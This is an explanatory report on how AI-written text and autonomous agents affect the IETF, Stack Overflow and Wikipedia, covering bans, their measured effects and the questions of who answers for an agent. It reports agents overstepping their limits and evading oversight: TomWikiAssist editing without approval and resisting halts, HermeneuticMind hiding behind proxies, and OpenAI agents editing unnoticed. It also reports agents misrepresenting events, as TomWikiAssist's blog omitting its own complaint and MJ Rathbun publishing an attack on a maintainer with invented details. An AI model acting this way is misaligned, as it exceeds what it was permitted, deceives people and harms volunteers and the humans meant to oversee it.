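# Norms for AI agents taking part in expert deliberative communities

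## What are expert deliberative communities, and how do AI systems take part?

An expert deliberative community is a group that decides questions in its field by open argument among informed participants. Programmers, encyclopedia editors, scientists and internet engineers run such groups, mostly in writing and without pay. Some people now use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to correct or write what they post in these groups, and some AI systems choose what to post by themselves.

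One familiar example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers post questions about faulty code, other programmers answer, and readers vote the answers up or down. Wikipedia's editors write an encyclopedia and argue over disputed passages on the "talk page" attached to each article. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, an author posts an argument or an early result and other members look for flaws in it. In peer review at a machine-learning conference, a few reviewers write reports on each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher weighs the exchange and recommends a decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does most of its work on mailing lists. An engineer circulates a draft standard, others object to parts of it, and the group keeps revising the draft until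 it has answered every objection.

### How these groups decide

The IETF has described its method more exactly than most. Its participants like to quote the engineer Dave Clark, who said in a 1992 talk, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." The IETF has participants but no formal members, so nobody could draw up a list of voters. It relies instead on "rough consensus", and *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how that ought to work. The chair of a working group looks for objections. A good chair asks whether anyone cannot live with design A, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it, because somebody always prefers another design. The group then changes the design to meet the objection or explains why the flaw is worth accepting. If the objector still holds out, the chair has to judge on technical grounds whether the group has really considered the point.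 If it has, the rough consensus stands, and the objector may appeal.

Resnick used two invented cases to show how much consensus differs from voting. In the first, a hundred people write that a new protocol is ready, while a few others warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic builds up. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, even though most people support the protocol. In the second, a handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm over a colleague's more elegant one, and the colleague recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post in favour of the elegant one. The chair writes back to each of them, asking for any information that the group has not already considered. None of them reply, because they thought they were voting, and the chair may declare consensus for the well-tested algorithm despite their hundred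 objections.

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, too, the quality of an argument matters more than whether a majority holds it. Editors treat polls as structured discussions, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. Editors may not recruit only sympathetic participants or use a second account (a "sock puppet") to sway the outcome. Other communities give some weight to numbers. Stack Overflow ranks answers by votes, and conference reviewers give numerical scores, although the decision-maker can disregard a high average if one reviewer has found a fatal error.

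A group that decides by argued consensus can answer a hundred copies of one objection once, but it must answer a hundred different objections separately. Resnick held that a substantive point still needs an answer after the person who raised it has vanished. In 2014, the work of writing a distinct technical objection kept the number of them down. The chair's follow-up question worked for a similar reason, because the recruits had nothing to say. An AI system can send the chair a plausible reply in seconds, and a person must then read it and decide whether it is informed.

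The reader's time is the scarce resource. In February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general list about emails that looked as if people had fed a working group's discussion to a language model and pasted back the result. Moriarty (2026) quoted and answered his message in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. Hilliard wrote that a reply written by hand takes time and thought, whereas a generated one goes out at once, whether it is useful or garbage. He expected the practice to burn people out. Moriarty, who teaches, tells her students that she must not be the first person to read their assignments. When she is the first to read AI-generated text, it usually takes her significantly longer. On a list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, Hameed (2026) argued that open lists had worked earlier because one person could research, type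 and send only so much.

Reputation helps readers ration their attention. On Stack Overflow it is a number next to the user's name. On a mailing list readers rely on memory, and someone who has read an engineer's messages for ten years knows roughly how much checking the next one needs. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) reports that several IETF participants raised this point. Readers learn to interpret a sender's "voice", and an AI system placed in between alters it, perhaps completely when the model is updated. Gropper (2026), on the same W3C list as Hameed, instead argued from reputation that restricting the tool is unfair to anyone willing to take full responsibility, because an offensive post should harm its sender's reputation just as much whatever tool produced it. Gropper conceded that the list had no way to enforce that responsibility, which matters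 because a new account has no reputation to lose.

Good faith, the presumption that others mean well and want to get the answer right, also saves attention, because nobody has to investigate motives before replying. It is also why experts bother with confused newcomers, some of whom will learn and later share the work. Farrell and Feng recorded the point that AI-written messages make it harder to tell whether a poorly informed sender is willing to learn.

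### Three degrees of AI involvement

Take Resnick's protocol with no way to slow down, and suppose that an engineer in the working group wants to comment on the draft.

She might write the comment herself and ask an AI system to fix the grammar and check whether she missed a relevant passage. The result is AI-assisted text, in which the ideas and most of the wording are a person's. If the chair asks at what load the trouble starts, she can answer from her own knowledge.

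AI-written text is text whose wording comes mostly from an AI system, whoever posts it. The engineer could produce it by working out the objection herself, explaining it to the system in her first language and having it compose the English. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, follows a similar routine. An AI assistant scans the mailbox for relevant threads, Feng reads the original messages and settles on a position, and the assistant writes a draft. Feng sends the draft back, sometimes several times, until the answer to "does this say what I meant" is yes. Feng then sends the message personally and takes full responsibility for it, which is known as vouching when it covers every claim. The engineer could instead give the system the draft standard, ask what is wrong with it, and paste the answer into an email. The comment about congestion might be identical, but she would have to go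 back to the system to answer the chair's question.

Feng draws the line at delegated thinking, in which a person asks the system what position to take and signs the output. Feng admits that this line blurs, because a system used to test an argument can turn up considerations that change it. Readers have a harder time telling the difference because they see only the message. The joint draft came about because a reader took a message for machine output and stopped engaging with its sender, who had used AI to express independently developed ideas. The two then wrote the draft together. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia face the same ambiguity in their bans on AI-written text, as does academic publishing, where AI help with wording is already common. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, 89% of papers in PubMed Central, a large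 archive of biomedical research, were written with such help.

In the third version, an autonomous agent writes to the list instead of an engineer. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and posts contributions without a person approving each one, and its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. The operator has told this agent to follow standards work on network performance and to contribute where it can. The agent finds the draft, simulates the protocol under heavy traffic and, when the protocol fails, joins the list and posts the objection. It answers the chair within a minute and comments on four other drafts the same evening. The operator may not hear about any of this until somebody complains.

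By late 2026, AI agents could do much more than the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered one prompt at a time in a browser window. An agent could run an email account, read years of a list's archive, write and execute code to test a claim, keep notes for weeks and return to a thread when someone replied. The strongest models could do expert technical work, so an agent's objection might well be right. Agents could also act badly without anyone telling them to. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, wrote that within weeks, agents acting alone had replaced people pasting in AI output. One of these agents submitted a code change and, when the maintainer rejected it, published an article attacking his character. An agent called TomWikiAssist also caused a dispute on Wikipedia. Stanciuc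 (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and that nobody detected them until late August.

Text that a person pastes from a model can look identical to an agent's own post. In *Slow summer*, Burns (2026) asked the policy list of ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, whether requiring a human to do the posting is "a distinction without a difference", given that a human can simply echo a model's words. The requirement may make no difference to the text, but it still matters to the community, because a person who has to press "send" cannot be on forty lists at once and has a name that others can hold to account.

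### What the norms have to settle

Disclosure means telling readers that an AI system took part, and how. It can be a line at the foot of a message, a full description of the writer's workflow, or a permanent label on an agent's account. Opinions differ on how much AI involvement should require disclosure. Farrell and Feng recommend constant transparency, arguing that describing one's workflow builds trust. One participant in the IETF discussion replied, in effect, that declarations could become too common to be useful, like cookie banners.

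Volume is how much a participant contributes, in number and length of messages. It creates reader burden, the time and attention that others spend reading, checking or answering a contribution. This raises the question of what limit should apply to a writer who can produce another message with almost no effort. AFRINIC, ARIN's counterpart in Africa, faced this question in July 2026, when near-identical objections flooded its policy list during the final call for comments on a proposal. El-Nakhal, a co-chair of the policy group, suspected that AI tools were involved. In *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02*, El-Nakhal (2026) accepted AI for summarising and proofreading but asked posters to respect the time and effort of everyone else on the list. The co-chair also recalled a similar but slower episode in 2020, so flooding can happen without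 a language model, though using one makes it much easier.

Procedural deference is following a community's rules and its moderators' decisions, even while disagreeing. Epistemic deference is giving another's judgment more weight than one's own on a question of fact. An agent whose chair tells it to drop the congestion argument can stop posting and still hold that the protocol will fail. The matplotlib agent did not show even procedural deference, which is already required of human participants. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) sets out a policy for disruptive participation that offers people "kindness and grace, but not endless patience". Epistemic deference is harder to write into a rule, which would have to specify when an agent with good evidence should yield to experienced people who disagree with it, and when they should yield to the agent.

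Persuasion is an attempt to change what others believe or decide, by argument or by other means. These communities exist for argument, so the problems come mostly from other means, such as flattery, pressure on a person's reputation, or several accounts that pose as independent voices. Ben Roberts, a participant in the AFRINIC dispute, believed he was seeing such accounts. They were anonymous, posted almost the same essay and backed one another up, and he thought automated agents very probably controlled them. He inferred this from the style and the recycled paragraphs, and had no proof. A further question is whether an AI system may try to win an argument at all, and if so, by what means. On the ARIN list, Fernando Frediani held that people may polish their text with AI as long as humans review and send it, but that no AI should post to a list meant for human discussion. Burns replied that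 an open list exists to attract the best arguments, and asked whether its members should ignore those that come from AI. Burns's case is strongest where readers can check the argument, for instance by rerunning the agent's simulation of the congested network. It is weaker where checking would take a week and readers would normally judge a message by who sent it.

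## Why did Stack Overflow and Wikipedia ban AI-written text?

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released the chatbot. English Wikipedia adopted a comparable rule for its articles in March 2026. In both communities, volunteers found that people could post AI-written text much faster than anyone could check it. The two communities differ over what a person may still do with an AI system, and researchers disagree about whether bans like Stack Overflow's helped.

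### The ban on Stack Overflow

The few volunteer moderators on the site that first weekend wrote the ban, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* still gives their reasons. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and they took almost no effort to produce. Many of the people posting them didn't know enough to check them, or didn't bother.

Readers can most easily recognize and vote down a bad answer when it looks bad. If a model recommends a nonexistent database function in fluent prose with a tidy code sample, only a reader who knows that database or runs the code will notice. Stack Overflow's moderators wrote in their original notice, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, that spotting a bad answer often took a detailed read by someone with "at least some subject matter expertise" ("at least some" is now "significant" in the current version). Thousands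 of AI-written answers had arrived within days, and the volunteers could not keep up.

The moderators decided to act against users rather than individual posts, because someone whose generated answer is deleted can post ten more. They may sanction anyone they believe to have used a generative AI system, even if the post would otherwise be acceptable. This is harsh on someone who posts a correct answer, but it spares the moderators from judging every answer on its merits, which they could not keep up with.

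They called the policy temporary because they did not think a few people on a weekend shift had the right to impose a permanent one. Users then voted heavily for it on the site's discussion board. Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the company that runs the network let each site choose its own rule. On sites that permit AI-written text, posters must credit it as they would anyone else's work.

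By July 2026 the ban covered all generative AI systems and everything users post except their own profile text. Users may not paste a model's reply to a question or use a model to reword an answer, so an expert who knows the solution but uses a model to improve the English also breaks the rule.

### The moderators' strike

On 30 May 2023 the company told moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for posting AI-written text. Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, gave the reasons in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*. The company had tested detectors (software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text) and found an "alarmingly high rate of false positives". While detectors were in use, suspensions had risen sharply among people who had posted little or nothing before. Beaudette wrote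 that some of them had posted original questions and answers.

The moderators disputed this account. They said that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions, and that the company's private instructions went further than its public ones, forbidding them to act on AI-written text in nearly all cases. Mithical, a moderator who helped write their open letter, told IT Brew that the company had left the sites' bans in place but made them impossible to enforce.

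The strike began on 5 June. Within four days, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Beaudette called this a small number of moderators, about 22%. Mithical said the strike included most, if not all, of the most active moderation teams, and that spam now often stayed up for half an hour or longer. Representatives of the two sides reached an agreement on 2 August, and Stack Overflow's ban remained in force.

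The strike was about more than AI. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* draws on more than 2,000 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 community members. The interviewees described years of frustration with a company that made decisions without consulting them, and the AI order looked like another such decision. Some people left for Codidact, a question-and-answer platform that its own community governs.

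### What the bans changed

Stack Overflow's ban seems to have reduced AI-written answers only briefly. In *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen ran a detector over answers posted around the time of ChatGPT's release. It labelled 1–2% of answers as AI-written before the release, though most of those were probably false positives. The share rose to 3.5% after the release, fell on the day of the ban and then appeared to rebound. Burtch and colleagues judged the ban "effectively unenforceable".

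Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found a more lasting drop. They compared 18 Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI-written text by April 2023 with similar communities that had not. Before the bans, a detector flagged about the same share of answers as AI-written in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others. Some AI-written answers still got through, but the bans seem to have deterred a fair number of people, at least in the first few months.

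The evidence for the period after that is weaker. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", appeared in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites other than Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, these words appeared about 14% more often than expected from their earlier trend. Liu repeated the analysis with 1,000 lists of ordinary words of similar frequency, and the largest rise was about 7%. The increase in the overused words was concentrated on sites where authors seldom edited their own answers. Many of the sites had rules against AI-written text at the time, but Liu had no record of which ones, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rules made a difference.

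The fullest study of Stack Overflow's ban is *Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, published in *Information Systems Research*. It compares the site with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum where people also ask for help with code. Using a difference-in-differences design, it subtracts the change on AskProgramming after the ban from the change on Stack Overflow over the same period. This isolates the effect of the ban only if the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

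*Unraveling the Impact* reports that, relative to the subreddit, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more positive in tone and more complex, and received more upvotes. Users also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

The summary of *Unraveling the Impact* reports both "no discernible impact" on questions and a noticeable decrease in their number. The tables in the online appendix suggest that the first statement is about how people wrote their questions and the second is about how many they posted. The length, tone and complexity of questions did not measurably change. Their number fell, but the estimated drop was less than a tenth of the drop in answers, and it was not statistically significant in one robustness check. The decline in answers is better supported, and it was larger among users with higher reputation, whom a site of this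 kind most needs to keep.

Stack Overflow's ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so changes on the site that winter could have come from either the ban or ChatGPT itself. Comparing the site with the subreddit can separate the two only if ChatGPT affected both places equally, and it probably didn't. According to INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of the release, relative to similar platforms whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no such fall in Reddit communities where people go for information, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of that size. If programmers took their questions to ChatGPT, or beginners never opened a Stack Overflow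 account because a chatbot had already helped them, this would therefore look like an effect of the ban in the comparison.

The results on quality have other weaknesses. Answers on Stack Overflow improved relative to those on AskProgramming, but this would also happen if AI-written answers made AskProgramming worse. Upvotes are also an unreliable measure of quality here. They reflect what readers liked, and Stack Overflow's moderators had banned AI-written answers because such answers looked better than they were.

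Borwankar and colleagues tried to address these problems by studying Italy, where the whole country temporarily lost access to ChatGPT. They report that the results there confirmed their findings. The Italian case helps with the timing problem because people lost a tool they were already using. But it is a less direct test of a community's rule, because Italians could not use ChatGPT for any purpose, including finding an answer before writing it up by hand.

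*Unraveling the Impact* also reports an experiment with 440 people recruited online. Participants imagined answering a question on a forum that had just prohibited generative AI. Half imagined that AI remained available elsewhere, as with Stack Overflow, and half that it did not, as in Italy. They rated how their behaviour would change on a scale from −2 to 2. On average they expected to put in more effort (0.62) and be friendlier (0.38), but to show only slightly more depth of knowledge (0.11). The paper's appendix presents this as direct evidence that contributors change how they write. However, participants were unlikely to say they would try less hard, and none of them had to write an answer.

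Comparing Stack Exchange sites with one another avoids the trouble with Reddit. Ma and colleagues found that bans raised the number of questions by 13% on average but lowered the share with an accepted answer within eight hours by 3.3 percentage points. Only about 16% of questions got one that quickly to begin with, so the share fell by about a fifth. Both effects came entirely from communities outside science and technology, such as those about culture or the arts. The communities adopted their bans on different dates, which can bias the standard calculation, so Ma and colleagues repeated it with a method designed for staggered dates. The overall effects were then no longer statistically significant, but the effects outside science and technology remained.

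Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from the same network. In their analysis, bans reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. They argue that the human answers that replaced AI-written ones were even worse on average, and that people then asked less because they got less in return. Ma and colleagues point out that Stack Overflow dominated the communities in that study. Both results may be right for different subjects, but the rise in questions that Ma and colleagues found is not evidence that a ban helps a programming site.

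### How Wikipedia arrived at its ban

The day after Stack Overflow's ban, longtime Wikipedia editor Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to draft a new article, "Artwork title". When another editor tried it on a different topic, ChatGPT produced a decent overview with made-up citations. Editors began drafting a policy in 2023, but the community considered a ban too harsh, given how much time the tools could save. Some drafts merely advised people unfamiliar with language models to avoid them.

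Meanwhile, the clean-up work grew. Wikipedia volunteers set up WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and remove poor AI-written text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024 were written at least partly with AI. Some were harmless articles on ordinary topics, while others promoted businesses or political interests. One editor who reviewed new submissions complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

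In August 2025, Wikipedia editors extended speedy deletion, which skips the usual week or so of discussion, to suspected AI-written articles. These typically contained phrases a chatbot had addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the clean-up group, called the measure a "band-aid". It caught careless cases, but someone who deleted the chatbot's phrase could still keep a bad article up for a week.

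Wikipedia adopted a first guideline on 24 November 2025. Under it, editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but they could still add AI-written paragraphs to the millions of existing articles. Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

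They replaced it on 20 March 2026. Quartz, citing 404 Media and The Verge, reported a vote of 40 to 2, which fits Adair's description of overwhelming support among more than 40 editors.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know the source language well enough to check the translation. The first exception permits much of what this report calls AI-assisted text, which Stack Overflow forbids. Feng's IETF routine, in which the assistant writes the draft and the person corrects it, would break both sites' rules.

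Wikipedia is also more cautious about punishment. Because some people naturally write a little like a language model, the guideline requires more than stylistic signs for sanctions. It directs editors to consider whether the text complies with the encyclopedia's content policies and what else the person has recently contributed. Autonomous agents such as TomWikiAssist are subject to a separate, much older requirement that a person approve and supervise every bot.

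The guideline applies only to the English edition, but other language editions also use some of the software that supports it. On 24 September 2026 English Wikipedia turned on a warning for people who paste text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot, and the other editions received it two weeks later. Another filter, added that same month, checks for citations that may have come from an AI system.

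Wikipedia objects to AI-written text largely because of citations. Its articles must rest on published sources, and readers should be able to find each claim in the source cited for it. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, has watched how its own newcomers use AI since ChatGPT appeared. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* recounts that the group's staff at first concentrated on whether the citations were real. By January 2026 the group was warning that AI-written text often failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not support what the text said. This is harder to catch than an invented book, which can be exposed in a minute. If the book exists and is on the right subject, somebody has to get it and read the relevant pages, which may take longer than writing the paragraph properly would have.

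### The case against bans

Critics of bans worry about losing contributors. False accusations are most likely to hurt newcomers, who have no track record to point to, and Beaudette's account of the suspensions lends this worry some support. Wang and Zheng's results suggest that the people who remain may not make up for the loss. Defenders can answer that AI-written text also drives people away, starting with the volunteers who have to clean it up. The ban also probably did not cause most of Stack Overflow's decline. Monthly questions have fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*. Whatever the site's rules are, a programmer who can get an answer from a chatbot in seconds has little reason to post a question.

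Bans are also harder on people writing in a second language. An engineer in São Paulo may know why a program crashes but struggle to explain it in English. Stack Overflow doesn't let her use a model to reword her explanation. Wikipedia's exception for refinements would give her some help, but its editors warn that a model asked only to polish a sentence can change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. Stack Overflow's moderators have a practical reason to be stricter, because her reworded answer may look just like one from someone who didn't understand the problem.

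The models have also improved. In July 2026, Stack Overflow still justified its ban by saying that AI systems give correct answers too rarely. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2022, but it doesn't fit the strongest models of late 2026 well. Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that bans do more harm where models are good. They had two annotators rate ChatGPT's answers to questions from each community. Where the ratings were high, a ban reduced the share of questions resolved within eight hours by about five percentage points and did not significantly increase the number of questions. Where the ratings were low, a ban increased the number of questions by more than a fifth and did not slow answers. As models improve, more communities will resemble those with high ratings.

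The ban can be defended even if AI answers are usually accurate, because someone still has to check them. If a model answers nine questions in ten correctly, a reader still has to find the wrong answer, and a poster who can't identify it adds nothing the asker couldn't have got directly from the model. On Wikipedia, even a true sentence has to be removed if no source supports it. This argument justifies removing text posted by people who don't understand it. It is a much weaker reason to remove an answer that an expert has tested and is willing to vouch for, but Stack Overflow's rule applies to both.

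As a compromise, Ma and colleagues suggest that a site mark simple factual questions as open to AI-written answers and reserve the rest for people. Askers with routine problems would get help sooner. Moderators would still have to recognise AI-written answers to the reserved questions, a task they and the company disagreed about in 2023.

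## Who answers for an AI agent that acts on its own?

Wikipedia decided long ago that whoever runs a bot, an automated program simpler than an AI agent, answers for it. Bots have edited the encyclopedia since 2002, under rules written for software that repeats one narrow task, usually at high speed. The AI agents that appeared in early 2026 picked their own tasks and worked at roughly a person's pace. When people objected, the agents argued back, and it was often unclear who, if anyone, was supervising them.

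### Wikipedia's rules for simple bots

Wikipedia's bot policy covers programs like ClueBot NG, which has removed vandalism from the site since 2010. As the policy stood in 2024, anyone who wanted to run a bot first had to file a public request stating precisely what it would do. The applicant had to be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, would usually allow a short trial, during which the operator checked the bot's edits and repaired its mistakes. Other editors could comment before the group approved or declined the task. A completely new task usually needed a new request.

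An approved Wikipedia bot runs from its own account, whose user page must identify the operator's account. The operator must repair any damage and answer questions promptly and civilly. Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot, so a complaint ought to reach a person. That person may stay pseudonymous, because the policy requires a link to the operator's Wikipedia account, not a legal name.

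Nobody is generally required to stop a bot just because someone asks. Many bots have a stop button on their user page. An editor who sees a serious malfunction should try that button first, then talk to the operator. If neither works, or the matter is urgent, an administrator can block the account. Administrators may also block any unapproved bot on sight.

Wikipedia's editors are this strict because a bot can edit far faster than a person, gets less scrutiny per edit, and can do a lot of damage if it goes wrong. Bots are customarily limited to twenty edits a minute unless the operator has explicit approval for more. Unsupervised bots generally may not even correct spelling, since nobody can foresee every case where an apparent mistake is intentional.

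By that standard, an agent that writes whole articles has little chance of approval. The rules cover it, because every bot that edits pages needs permission, but it is hard to notice. A program that makes a thousand edits in an hour stands out, while an agent that makes ten a day on various subjects looks like a keen new editor. A clause on "bot-like editing" lets administrators act against disruptive high-speed or large-scale edits without proving that a program made them, but it doesn't help when an account makes only a few edits, slowly.

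Wikipedia's editors were arguing about this in February 2026. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia, describes a discussion with more than 140 comments. Some editors thought the clause on bot-like editing was enough, while others pointed out that an agent could easily imitate a person's pace. Even at that pace, an agent could edit without breaks. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the current guideline against AI-written articles, told Adair that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor using a language model.

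### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets, which The Wikipedian judged a competent summary that would pass a casual look but not an expert's. Volunteers review every new article on the site, and on 6 March they flagged this one as AI-generated because they recognised the writing style. The account's speed had not alerted them, although the agent later said it had edited "at scale".

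When the reviewers raised the matter, the account replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act on its own from somebody's computer. It also posted a notice on its user page stating that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for the accuracy and sourcing of everything it added.

The admission was useful to editors, but the promise to take responsibility meant very little. When a person vouches for an article, other editors can hold later mistakes against that person's record. An agent's record lasts only as long as its account, and its operator can open a new one.

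An administrator then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Less than a week later, the same administrator returned to the account's talk page, where blocked users can usually still write, and asked what the agent's purpose had been and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. TomWikiAssist wrote in *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its own blog, that the operator had set a general direction but the agent had picked the articles. The operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

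The agent's reply on the talk page also gave a full name for its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing one another's real identities, but nobody could say who had broken the rule in this case, or whether the name was correct. If the operator had applied for approval, a link to his Wikipedia account would have been enough. Instead, according to the agent, one editor then asked it for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts.

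Editors twice tried to halt the agent directly, and only the first attempt worked. The agent then posted a complaint about an editor's conduct. It said the editor had broken Wikipedia's civility rules by calling it a "clanker" (a slur for robots), and it also cited the rules on harassment. It argued that asking who its operator was amounted to a personal attack on him. Because its account was blocked, it could not post to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint there. An administrator removed its access to the talk page instead.

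In *The Interrogation*, published on 12 March, the agent called the block fair because it had never applied for approval, and portrayed the editors' questions as hostile. The Wikipedian noticed that the agent left out the complaint it had filed. The agent also posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Under the bot policy, an operator answers for everything the bot's account contributes. This includes an operator who supervises the program badly, letting it choose its own articles and not reading them. TomWikiAssist wrote in the blog post that talk pages and block appeals presuppose someone who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next. It called itself "Not quite a bot. Not quite a person." That may be a fair description of the software, but the operator is still responsible for it.

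The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software firm. He told the news site 404 Media that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he had thought the agent could do "a decent job" of adding them. In the same interview, relayed by Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to identify him. He also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts, which had looked like a spontaneous protest by the agent, may have started with a hint from him. He later told Nieman Lab that the editors had seemed "quite disoriented and terrified", according to a summary in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

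### Agents that do not identify themselves

On 19 March, a week after that blog post, editors reported a second suspected agent to the administrators. The account, HermeneuticMind, had been making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet addresses and make an account harder to trace. It went quiet without disclosing anything or filing a complaint, and an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian's coverage does not name an operator.

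Both accounts ended up blocked, and the one that admitted what it was had to answer far more questions. An operator who compared the two cases might well decide that his next agent should not disclose that it is an AI. But the admission saved the editors from having to prove that they were dealing with a program, and it led to an explanation of who had chosen the articles. In HermeneuticMind's case they had only a suspicion. One editor observed in the February discussion that they would have to treat an agent and a person pretending to be one in much the same way.

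Neither account was especially hard to catch, so we can infer little from them about how many others there are. OpenAI's agents had been editing a German programming wiki for months before anyone noticed. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had also found traces of OpenAI's agents on its own sites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages without following the rules on disclosure and approval. In some edits they apparently tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. They also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool in the same way.

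The Wikimedia Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, according to Gil (2026), in *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agents Across Its Platforms*. But it thought their heavy traffic might have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services, and it was concerned about how difficult such incidents were to investigate. Although the operator was a large company with a public address, the foundation had to work out afterwards that the agents were probably OpenAI's. Requiring operators to apply in advance can't do much about this, because they apply only when they expect their software to edit Wikipedia, and no one will have applied for an agent that ends up there in the middle of another task.

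### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An AI agent attacked matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 under its own name, MJ Rathbun, while its operator stayed hidden. Shambaugh told the story in a series of posts on The Shamblog. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and its volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor code written with AI, so they had begun requiring any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change. MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw like TomWikiAssist, submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine.

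Shambaugh's second reason was that matplotlib's maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. He had found the possible speed-up and written up the problem, the solution and the measurements. As he explained on The Shamblog, this took him longer than making the change would have. The write-up was meant to give a new programmer a safe way to learn, so the effort was wasted if an agent did the task. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would have turned it down whoever had sent it.

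The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words entitled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and prejudiced against AI, and it presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These generally came from people who had followed a link to the agent's post and had not seen his account or the original exchange.

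Shambaugh obtained a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where the code change was submitted. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. On The Shamblog he took this as good evidence that it was running autonomously, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction at any point in that period.

The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of their statement on The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. The blog let the operator check in occasionally instead of getting messages. When the agent did report a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading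 it before it was published. After hearing of the criticism, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. Their apology to Shambaugh began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

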